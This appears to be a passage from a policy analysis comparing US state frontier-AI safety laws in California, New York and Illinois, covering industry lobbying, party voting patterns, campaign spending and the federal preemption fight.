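The newer bill is at least as strong as the vetoed one in some respects. Large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they make of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

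### The late amendments

Most of the cuts came on 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes them to "opposition concerns". Besides the changes in the table, the amendments protected companies that make false statements in good faith and barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk. They also narrowed incident reporting, so a developer now has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury.

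It is unclear who asked for each change, and Wiener's office told San Francisco Public Press that it could not say. His spokesman told the newspaper that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. Wiener also held talks with TechNet, a trade group, and Anthropic gave technical help.

At least one late change made the bill stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 victims in an earlier draft to 50 in the final text. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the privacy committee, had questioned the higher number at a hearing.

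The September cuts seem to have been an attempt to calm the companies and secure Newsom's signature. They were probably not needed to win a majority, since the privacy committee had voted 10 to 0 on 16 July for a version with audits and fines of up to $10 million.

### A smaller and quieter opposition

San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to SB 1047. The Assembly committee listed nine opponents of SB 53, four of which were willing to accept the bill with further amendments.

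Days before SB 53 passed, Anthropic endorsed it. In its letter to legislators, the company said it would prefer a federal law, but AI would keep advancing without "consensus in Washington". It praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic also had a competitive reason to support it. The company already published a safety policy and test results, and it warned that without a law, rivals might cut back on safety work to compete.

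On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI did not oppose the bill by name. Transformer reports that Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called OpenAI's interest in consistent rules "very disingenuous" because the company had never set out principles for federal regulation. OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted. The state may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, but only if they are at least as strict.

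Google took no public position, and Meta set up a political fund to resist AI regulation in California. Both companies, along with Amazon, also belonged to the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties with AI Bill*. The Chamber of Progress complained of heavy paperwork for start-ups, although no start-up with revenue under $500 million would have to write a safety framework.

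The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for his amendments but asked for 60 days to correct violations and a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that others have substantially modified. They also objected that the revenue threshold left out small companies with dangerous models. They could quote Newsom's own experts, who had warned against thresholds based on company size and cited DeepSeek as an example of what such thresholds could miss. Yet according to Gizmodo, the lighter duties for smaller companies were partly a response to requests from the technology industry.

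### The votes by party

Despite these concessions, most Republicans who voted in the Assembly opposed SB 53, so it did not pass by consensus. The table matches the names in the Assembly's journal with members' parties.

| Assembly vote | Democrats: yes, no, not voting | Republicans: yes, no, not voting | Party gap, members voting | Party gap, all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | 46, 7, 9 | 2, 9, 6 | 69 points | 62 points |
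| SB 53, September 2025 | 55, 0, 5 | 4, 7, 9 | 64 points | 72 points |

The party gap shrank slightly among members who voted but widened when all members are counted. The main change was among Democrats, none of whom voted against SB 53. Most of the Republicans who did not vote on it seem to have been avoiding a choice, since all nine had voted for a gambling bill immediately before.

Republican support fell as the bill grew. Three Republicans on the judiciary committee voted for the short version on 1 July, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025). After Wiener added the safety duties, only one of the four Republicans on the privacy committee voted yes. The other three did not vote (Plural Policy). Assembly member Alexandra Macedo voted for the short bill in July and against the full one in September. Diane Dixon, another Republican, asked Wiener at a hearing how the state could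 avoid stifling innovation, but voted for the bill in committee and on the floor.

The final Senate vote, 29–8, seems to fit the same pattern. The eight opponents were probably Republicans, and if so, all of them had supported the bill before it contained safety duties.

SB 53 nevertheless won the votes of more than two thirds of the members in both chambers, which SB 1047 had not, so the legislature could in theory have overridden a veto.

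### Why Newsom signed

Government Technology reports that Newsom hinted at his support for SB 53 in a conversation with former President Bill Clinton the week before signing it. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that the experts' report gave the state a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI and that SB 53 built on it. He offered the law as a "blueprint" for other places in the absence of national standards, and promised to align it with federal rules if Congress adopted strong ones. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced the law as a boost for the state's AI industry.

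In his signing message, Newsom did not mention his earlier complaint that SB 1047 left out smaller models, although SB 53 leaves them out too. In the law's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed".

Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 rules out some explanations for their different outcomes. Both bills included CalCompute without guaranteed funding, so that support for AI can't explain why only one became law. Less partisan conflict can't explain it either, since most Assembly Republicans who voted opposed both bills. The framing changed only partly. Wiener spoke more about transparency in 2025, but SB 53 still deals with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape human control.

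The best-supported explanation for why SB 53 became law is that it imposed weaker duties than SB 1047. It dropped the parts of the earlier bill that had most worried companies and investors. This accounts for the smaller opposition and for Anthropic's firmer support, which the company linked to the absence of technical mandates. The industry was divided in both 2024 and 2025, but opponents fought less hard in 2025, when they had less to object to. By then, most frontier developers, though not Meta, had also signed the EU's code of practice, so they already had to write safety frameworks for Europe.

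The experts' report probably helped, but it's hard to say how much. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly for lacking an empirical basis, and the report provided one. Vetoing a bill built on advice he had commissioned would also have been awkward. But the report does not explain the bill's final form, which dropped the audit requirement even though the experts favored independent evaluation. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up independent organizations to assess AI systems. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law carries out one of the experts' main recommendations, but companies can choose whether to take part. This suggests that Newsom considered how much a requirement would burden companies as well as who had recommended it.

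In summer 2025, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in Congress, which left California free to enact SB 53. This does not explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing the 2024 bill, because no such ban existed in 2024 either. The attempt may have made state action seem more urgent, but Newsom had already written in his veto message that California might need to act alone.

Newsom's presidential ambitions could have pushed him either way. Transformer notes that signing would help him look tough on technology companies before a possible campaign in 2028, while Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". Both motives also existed in 2024, so they explain little unless their balance changed.

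Newsom had stayed silent on SB 1047, but in 2025 his office joined the talks on SB 53's text, so his power to veto could shape the bill before it reached him. Because the talks, the weaker duties and the experts' report all came together, it is not possible to tell from comparing the two bills whether he would have signed SB 53 if it had kept its audits, or SB 1047 if a similar report had supported it.

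### A first step or an empty one

Critics argue that the bill became acceptable only because legislators removed what would have made it effective. Transformer argues that without audits, enforcement is more "trust" than "verify", because the state may learn that a company has broken its own safety rules only if an insider speaks up. The law also protects fewer insiders than the vetoed bill did. It excludes contractors who test models for dangerous behavior, even though they may be among the first to see a problem.

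SB 53's narrower incident reporting rules could keep the state from getting a warning when it would be most useful. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, told San Francisco Public Press that the theft of a model's weights should be a "huge red flag", because a thief can remove the safeguards and then use the model to injure people. Under SB 53, the developer may not have to report the theft until someone has been hurt. Companies can also redact trade secrets from their published frameworks, and the law gives officials no power to check what was redacted.

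The maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The fine punishes a company for breaking the law's own rules, and victims could still sue under ordinary law, so it is misleading to divide the maximum by 50 victims and get $20,000 per life, as San Francisco Public Press does. Tsalidis thinks even a low fine is useful because companies would have no reason to comply without one.

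Supporters reply that disclosure has to come first when nobody knows exactly what the harms will be. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project calls SB 53 "evidence-generating policy" because incident reports and published assessments should help legislators decide which stricter rules are worth having. The law also makes companies' voluntary promises binding, and Transformer suggests courts could use the published frameworks to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. MultiState (2025) calls the law "a small step" that later legislation can build on.

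This is a good defense of the frameworks and the incident reports, but a weak defense of dropping the audits. If the purpose is to gather evidence, the state needs a way to check its accuracy, and an audit requirement starting in 2030 would have given companies more than four years to prepare. The argument for SB 53 as a first step also depends on later steps. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

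## New York and Illinois: a divided industry and campaign money

Newsom's office joined the talks on SB 53 before the California legislature's final vote. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated over her state's frontier bill six months after legislators had passed it, and her opening offer was essentially the text of SB 53. Illinois then took the same text and added the yearly outside audit that California and New York had both dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while several major technology trade groups opposed it.

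### A strict bill and a quick vote in New York

Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The draft that the State Senate printed on 3 June 2025 had much in common with SB 1047. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They would have had to publish a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The draft would also have protected employees and contractors who reported such risks.

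The sponsors amended the bill on 9 June. According to PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, the Senate Rules Committee approved it 20–0, the full Senate passed it 58–1 and the Assembly passed it, all on 12 June. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republicans voted yes. Two Republicans, Anthony Palumbo and George Borrello, cosponsored it.

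The New York Senate passed the bill by consensus, although it still banned unsafe releases. In California, most Assembly Republicans who voted opposed SB 53, which had no such ban. But New York legislators had little time to study the final text, and they know that the governor can negotiate changes after they vote, so a yes vote commits them to less than it would in most states.

Published accounts disagree about whether New York requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists a yearly audit among the law's requirements. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that New York requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show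 Your Work* (2026) reports that the state passed an audit requirement and later removed it.

The bill's texts contradict all three. The 3 June draft required a yearly audit, but the list of developers' duties that Hochul signed, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, does not include one. The only amendment between that draft and the vote came on 9 June, so the sponsors must have removed the audit then. An amendment before the governor's rewrite also removed the whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It is unclear who asked for either cut.

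The law as rewritten in 2026 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators and to state how far they were involved in assessing each new model (New York State Senate, 2026). It does not restore the audit, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could say so and still comply.

### How a governor trades a signature for amendments

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can sign it in exchange for the legislature's promise to change it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment, early the next year. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from a group that campaigns for open government, gives an example from 2022. Legislators had passed a bill letting the state comptroller review certain contracts above $85,000 before officials signed them, and Hochul agreed to sign the bill if they raised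 the threshold to $125,000.

The governor, the leaders of both chambers and the sponsors negotiate in private. Their agreement is not legally binding, but Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which either side had blocked a promised amendment. In The American Prospect, David Dayen compares the procedure to a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single provisions, although a New York governor needs the legislature's consent to every change. She gets that consent because she could veto the whole bill instead. Veteran lawmakers told City & State (2021) that the risk of a veto is always there, even when the governor does not mention it.

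Chapter amendments make near-unanimous votes easier, since a legislator with doubts can vote yes and leave the changes to the governor. They also spare the governor an unpopular veto. The 58–1 vote on the RAISE Act was on a text that Hochul later had almost completely replaced. In the EU, negotiators settle the text before the final vote, so that vote is on the version that becomes law.

### Ten days in December

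The legislature sent the bill to Hochul on 9 December 2025. She returned it the same day with the whole text crossed out and replaced by a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and other outlets, which cited people who had seen it. In *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Lapowsky reports that one of those people said signing this version would differ little from a veto. The companies it covered already had to follow the same rules in California, so New York would mainly have gained the power to punish them itself.

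The sponsors won back some of what Hochul had cut before she signed the bill on 19 December.

| | As passed, June 2025 | Hochul's offer, December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban | No ban |
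| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
| Incidents that count | Those showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly those that have done harm | Mostly those that have done harm |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

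The new threshold exempts well-funded start-ups with little revenue as well as small firms. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it has much revenue. The original threshold, together with the rule on smaller models, would also have covered Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

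The sponsors' most useful gain was probably a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It can write rules to carry out the law and consider requiring more information from developers, such as details of what happened after an incident. The office could tighten reporting without another legislative vote, though it cannot restore the ban on unsafe releases. In California, only the legislature can change most of SB 53's requirements. Large developers in New York must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its running costs.

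Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. They moved the law's start date to 1 January 2027. The original text had been due to take effect on 19 March, so New York's ban on unsafe frontier models was nominally in force for eight days.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 has the same $500 million revenue threshold and main duties as the California and New York laws, but it also requires an audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a qualified outside firm every year to carry out the audit. The firm may have no financial interest in the developer, according to an outline of the law by Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments. The developer must publish a summary and an edited copy of the audit report within 30 days and send both to the attorney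 general and the state's emergency management agency.

If a company's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests before release and acted on the results as promised. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the tests were any good. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow every step of its framework and still release something risky. He wants later laws to have outsiders evaluate the models themselves.

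The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May 2026, after four floor amendments, and the House passed it 110–0 six days later. All five opponents were Republicans. Democrats hold 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so at least 12 of the 19 Republicans voted yes. Support in the Senate differed between the parties by 26 to 29 points. In the House, at least 32 of the 40 Republicans voted yes. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

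Republican support is harder to explain than Democratic support, since the bill is stricter than the one most California Republicans had declined to support eight months earlier. Bargaining may partly explain it. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, the sponsor negotiated amendments with Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the emergency management agency. The amendments delayed the main duties and clarified that the bill created no new civil liability. The final law includes at least the delay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start for whistleblower protection and registration with the state, and January 2028 for the frameworks and audits. After enactment, Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) described the law to constituents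 without criticizing it.

The dangers had also become easier to believe in since 2024, when many critics of SB 1047 dismissed them as speculative. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said at the signing that people had already used AI to attack a town's water utility. He also alluded to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that the company had said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release publicly. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, compared AI to social media, which legislators had left mostly unregulated for years. Neither legislator raised a subject on which the parties had fixed positions.

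### The trade groups' objections

TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected to the audit in a Senate committee on 20 May. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certifications. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, calling the audit premature because nobody had yet certified auditors or agreed on how to conduct the audits.

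The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that audits do not start until 2028, which leaves time to develop methods, and that a legal requirement gives accounting and testing firms a reason to develop them. It also argues that the audit is limited in scope, because an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without settling how safe a model should be, a question on which experts disagree.

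The first reply is reasonable but optimistic. The EU also expected technical standards to be ready in time for its high-risk rules, and had to postpone the rules when they weren't. Illinois has an easier task, since it needs methods for only a handful of companies and one kind of check. The second reply answers most of TechNet's complaint about subjective judgments, provided the frameworks are specific, but some are not. The center itself quotes a company's statement that it "may" seek outside advice, and an auditor couldn't find that the company had broken such a statement. Audits could even encourage companies to make vaguer promises, which are harder to break. The law gives auditors no remedy for this, so the state would have to challenge weak frameworks itself.

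The trade groups' opposition is less surprising than the developers' support. Most of their members would never have to pay for an audit, but some might fear that legislators would extend the duty to smaller companies or other kinds of software once auditors existed. The groups also represent large developers that did not endorse the bill, and such companies can oppose a safety bill through a trade group without putting their own names to it. Google and Meta belonged to the Chamber of Progress when it opposed SB 53, and Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act.

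### Why large developers said yes

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, avoided taking a public position on SB 53 by name in 2025, and supported SB 315, which was stricter than SB 53, in 2026. Anthropic's position changed less. It hesitantly supported SB 1047 and later sent representatives to the Illinois signing. Both companies had practical reasons to accept these laws.

The major developers were already doing most of what New York's amended RAISE Act requires. The legislature wrote into the act that they had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. The law therefore adds little for them beyond the risk of a fine for breaking their own rules. It also makes it harder for rivals to compete by cutting back on safety work, which Anthropic had worried about in California.

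Matching laws are also cheaper to follow. California, New York and Illinois use the same revenue threshold and similar definitions of catastrophic risk, so a company can write one framework for all three and follow the strictest rule where they differ. For example, a developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours can easily report it to California at the same time, although California allows 15 days. An Illinois auditor will probably examine the same framework that the company publishes for the other two states, so Illinois may have given Californians much of the outside checking that their legislature removed from SB 53.

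Developers also hoped to influence national law. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the company still preferred federal rules, but that the three states could help create a "de facto national direction of travel". Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, with 20 percent of the population. If Congress writes a frontier law, it may well start from rules that companies already follow, and developers would much rather it copied SB 53 than SB 1047.

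Hochul had made a similar argument for her rewrite, calling the law a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The trade group Tech:NYC had urged her to match California for the same reason, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Bores and Gounardes agreed that states should build on California's law, but wanted it to be the minimum.

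### Did the companies write the rules?

Critics think the industry designed the matching laws. Gounardes said technology and venture capital firms had tried to write AI safety laws for the legislature. Events in New York partly support his complaint. Hochul proposed text from a California law that legislators had softened after industry objections, and Tech:NYC, a local trade group, had publicly asked her for it. Her proposal may even have gone further than the group wanted. Lapowsky's anonymous sources say Tech:NYC had told legislators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording.

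The main duties in these laws do not apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded start-up can compete with OpenAI without publishing a framework or paying an auditor. This does not fit the usual form of the charge, that large companies want regulation because it keeps out smaller competitors. If the largest developers had designed the rules to hurt their rivals, they would have wanted a lower threshold.

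The companies set the limit on how strict these laws could be. All three laws omit the duties that developers fought hardest in 2024, especially the ban on unsafe releases and the new liability for catastrophic harm. They also let each company write the safety rules it must follow. Legislators still got more than the companies had conceded in California, including faster incident reports in New York and audits in Illinois. That limit can evidently change, since California had dropped its audit requirement only eight months before OpenAI and Anthropic supported one in Illinois.

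This helps explain why an audit requirement was part of a vetoed bill in 2024 but won a vote of 110 to 0 in 2026. SB 1047's auditor would have checked whether a company met a standard of reasonable care, under a law that also let the state sue over a disaster. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company keeps its own promises. By 2026 the companies had spent years writing such promises down, and two of the best-known developers told legislators they could accept the audit.

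### Campaign money and the Bores race

Not everyone who financed the industry's politics shared the companies' support for mild state laws. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI endorsed an AI safety bill in Illinois while Brockman was helping to fund the super PAC's attacks on the sponsor of a similar bill in New York.

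Bores was running for the Manhattan congressional seat that Democrat Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future made him its main target. Its first advertisement appeared in December 2025, in the same week as Hochul's rewrite, and described the RAISE Act as a threat to innovation and jobs. By the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, the group had spent roughly $8 million against him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

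Supporters of regulation spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* reports that Public First Action, a group linked to Anthropic, spent about $11 million. Together with other groups tied to Anthropic, it spent $19.26 million, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

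Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 35 percent to 39. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act, according to the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary*, so the result does not show that voters rejected AI regulation. He also had Nadler's backing, and the other candidates included a member of the Kennedy family. The attacks may have helped Bores in one respect, because being the industry's main target made him nationally known. The district is so Democratic that the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) called Lasher's victory in November all but certain. A supporter of the RAISE Act was therefore likely to go to Congress whichever of the two won the primary.

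Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that the Manhattan race was the only one so far that both sides of the AI debate had fought over. Leading the Future had raised over $100 million and taken part in nearly 30 races by late June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). By then, groups that favor lighter regulation had spent $22 million on the 2026 elections, and groups that favor stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million. Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return.

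### Did money change votes on bills?

No public evidence shows that campaign spending changed a legislator's vote on the RAISE Act or SB 315. Leading the Future, the best-known possible source of such influence, could not have affected the New York legislature's decisions on the RAISE Act, because legislators removed the audit and passed the bill in June 2025, two months before the group existed. Lobbying may have led to the audit's removal. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent over $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York, but no public evidence connects its spending to the 9 June amendment that removed the audit.

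There is a stronger case that campaign money influenced Hochul, who faced an election in 2026. Dayen reports that the investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC both held fundraisers for her in the weeks before she proposed her rewrite. Conway had opposed the bill for months and also supported the super PAC Leading the Future. San Francisco Public Press reports that the super PAC donated to her campaign too. One person who had seen the rewrite told Lapowsky that their "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared her.

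But supporters of the bill gave money too. Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul, and she still proposed to delete his entire bill. Her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, though any governor's spokesperson would be expected to say this. Hochul also had a reason for her changes unrelated to donations, since California had just enacted a law that she could copy. The timing is equally consistent with pressure from donors and with her stated wish for a common standard.

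Illinois provides better evidence about whether the threat of attack ads frightens legislators. Its House voted 110–0 for a stricter law in May 2026, while Leading the Future was spending millions to defeat Bores, and Pritzker signed it two weeks after Bores lost. If the New York campaign was meant to warn sponsors elsewhere, it did not work in Illinois. However, Illinois legislators had some protection because OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the bill. A sponsor who proposed a ban on unsafe releases would probably lose at least one company's support and have more reason to fear Leading the Future. Campaign money could have its largest effect on bills that legislators decide not to introduce, which roll calls don't record.

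## Republican states and the fight over federal preemption

Democrats control all three states with frontier safety laws. In January 2025, Langehennig wrote in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* that AI policy was becoming more partisan, with Republicans tending to favor minimal regulation. But Republicans wrote a broad AI law in Texas and a frontier safety bill in Utah, and most Republican governors opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. This brought them into conflict with President Donald Trump, a fellow Republican, who wants federal law to override most state rules on AI.

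### Virginia and Texas start from Colorado's law

In early 2025, legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills like Colorado's first law against algorithmic discrimination. Virginia's version, HB 2094, sponsored by Democrat Michelle Maldonado, would have made companies guard against discrimination by high-risk systems in decisions about jobs, loans, health care, housing and insurance, according to *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions* (Levi and Ridgway, 2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the bill had fewer requirements than Colorado's law.

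The milder bill nevertheless divided the parties more. Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025) records that it passed the House 51–47 and the Senate 21–19, and that the House then accepted the Senate's changes 52–46. Democrats held 51 of the 100 House seats, so at least one Republican must have voted yes in the last House vote. Democrats also held 21 of the 40 Senate seats, and Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) reports that the bill passed along party lines. The party gap in the Senate was therefore 100 points, compared with between 40 and 76 points in Colorado.

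On the day of the Senate vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, to veto the bill. It complained that nobody had properly studied how the rules on liability and impact assessments would affect small businesses. Consumer groups did not defend the bill. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that loopholes would have made it "almost meaningless in practice".

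Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March 2025, objecting to the burden on start-ups and small firms that lack large legal departments (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025). He could have returned the bill with amendments but didn't, and the House let the veto stand on 2 April. Republican opposition was not the only obstacle, since Democrats have held the governorship and both chambers since January 2026, yet Brennen's review of the first half of that year mentions no Virginia law of this kind.

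In Texas, a Republican, Giovanni Capriglione, sponsored the Colorado-style bill. He introduced it in December 2024 and abandoned it in March 2025, after business and free-market groups attacked it. His new bill, HB 149, passed by consensus. The House approved it 146–3 and the Senate 31–0, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025), and the House then accepted the Senate's amendments 121–17. Republicans held 88 of the 150 House seats and Democrats 62, so even if all 29 members who did not vote yes on the amendments were Democrats, more than half of the Democrats supported the bill.

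The second Texas bill differs from the first mainly in that it prohibits only intentional misuse. Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects far more Black applicants than white ones, though nobody meant it to. Colorado's first law would have required the landlord to look for that pattern and take reasonable care to prevent it. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) does not require the landlord to look for it, and a difference in results is not enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate.

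The law also bans systems designed to encourage suicide, violence or crime, and chatbots that pose as children in sexual conversations. State agencies may not give people social scores and must tell people when they are dealing with AI. A violation that a company cannot fix carries a fine of up to $200,000, ten times the maximum in Colorado's first law. But companies get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, and they have a defense if they discover it through their own testing.

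HB 149 includes a sandbox in which developers can test products for up to 36 months with protection from enforcement. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the sandbox and the law's protection against expensive lawsuits. The sandbox probably won fewer votes than the cuts, because Capriglione's first draft already had one and business groups still opposed it. Democrats were in the minority and could choose only between this law and none.

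HB 149 requires few private companies to do anything in advance, so the vote is weak evidence of how Texas Republicans would treat a reporting or audit duty. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, still called the bill excessive, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*.

### A 99–1 vote that hid a closer fight

Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on 22 June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In his signing message, he wrote that he was signing because nobody yet knew what federal law would require. If Congress passed the moratorium, he would tell state agencies to do whatever was necessary to keep their federal money. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

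The moratorium was part of Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate's version, states that regulated AI would have lost only their access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Many state Republicans still objected. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter against it. Parents whose children had died after harm they linked to the internet also lobbied senators.

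Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, negotiated a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy. But the exemptions did not cover state rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics argued that almost any rule could fit that description. Blackburn withdrew her support and told MeriTalk that the text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

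On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote to keep it.

Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed, so at least one senator who voted to remove it still wanted it. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. PBS reports that Cruz blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups for the failure, but did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also opposed the moratorium. Without their opposition, Blackburn would have had less reason to abandon the deal.

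### The president's order

According to Hayden, writing for a conservative institute that favors state protections for children, a second attempt at preemption failed at the end of 2025, when supporters tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. On 11 December Trump issued an executive order instead, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

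An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order relies on pressure. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department joined the suit against Colorado four months later. The order also told officials to review state laws and consider withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It directed the White House to draft a national framework for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centers and some other subjects.

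The order may have discouraged some legislatures. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025, though the number of laws fell less, from 121 to 109. Party loyalty does not seem to be the main reason states held back, since 61 percent of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, not far below the 69 percent of states under full Democratic control.

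Broadband funding does not explain the pattern either. States without a new AI law had an average of $921 million at stake, compared with $742 million for states with one. Counting California, which was likely to pass AI laws later in the year, among the states with new laws would make their average the higher of the two.

These counts mix strict laws with very mild ones, so they cannot rule out an effect on what kinds of law states passed. Both Republican and Democratic states passed laws on health insurers' use of AI and on data centers, but by July no Republican state had passed a frontier law. The clearest evidence that the White House affected the kinds of law states passed comes from Utah.

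### Utah's bill and a one-sentence memo

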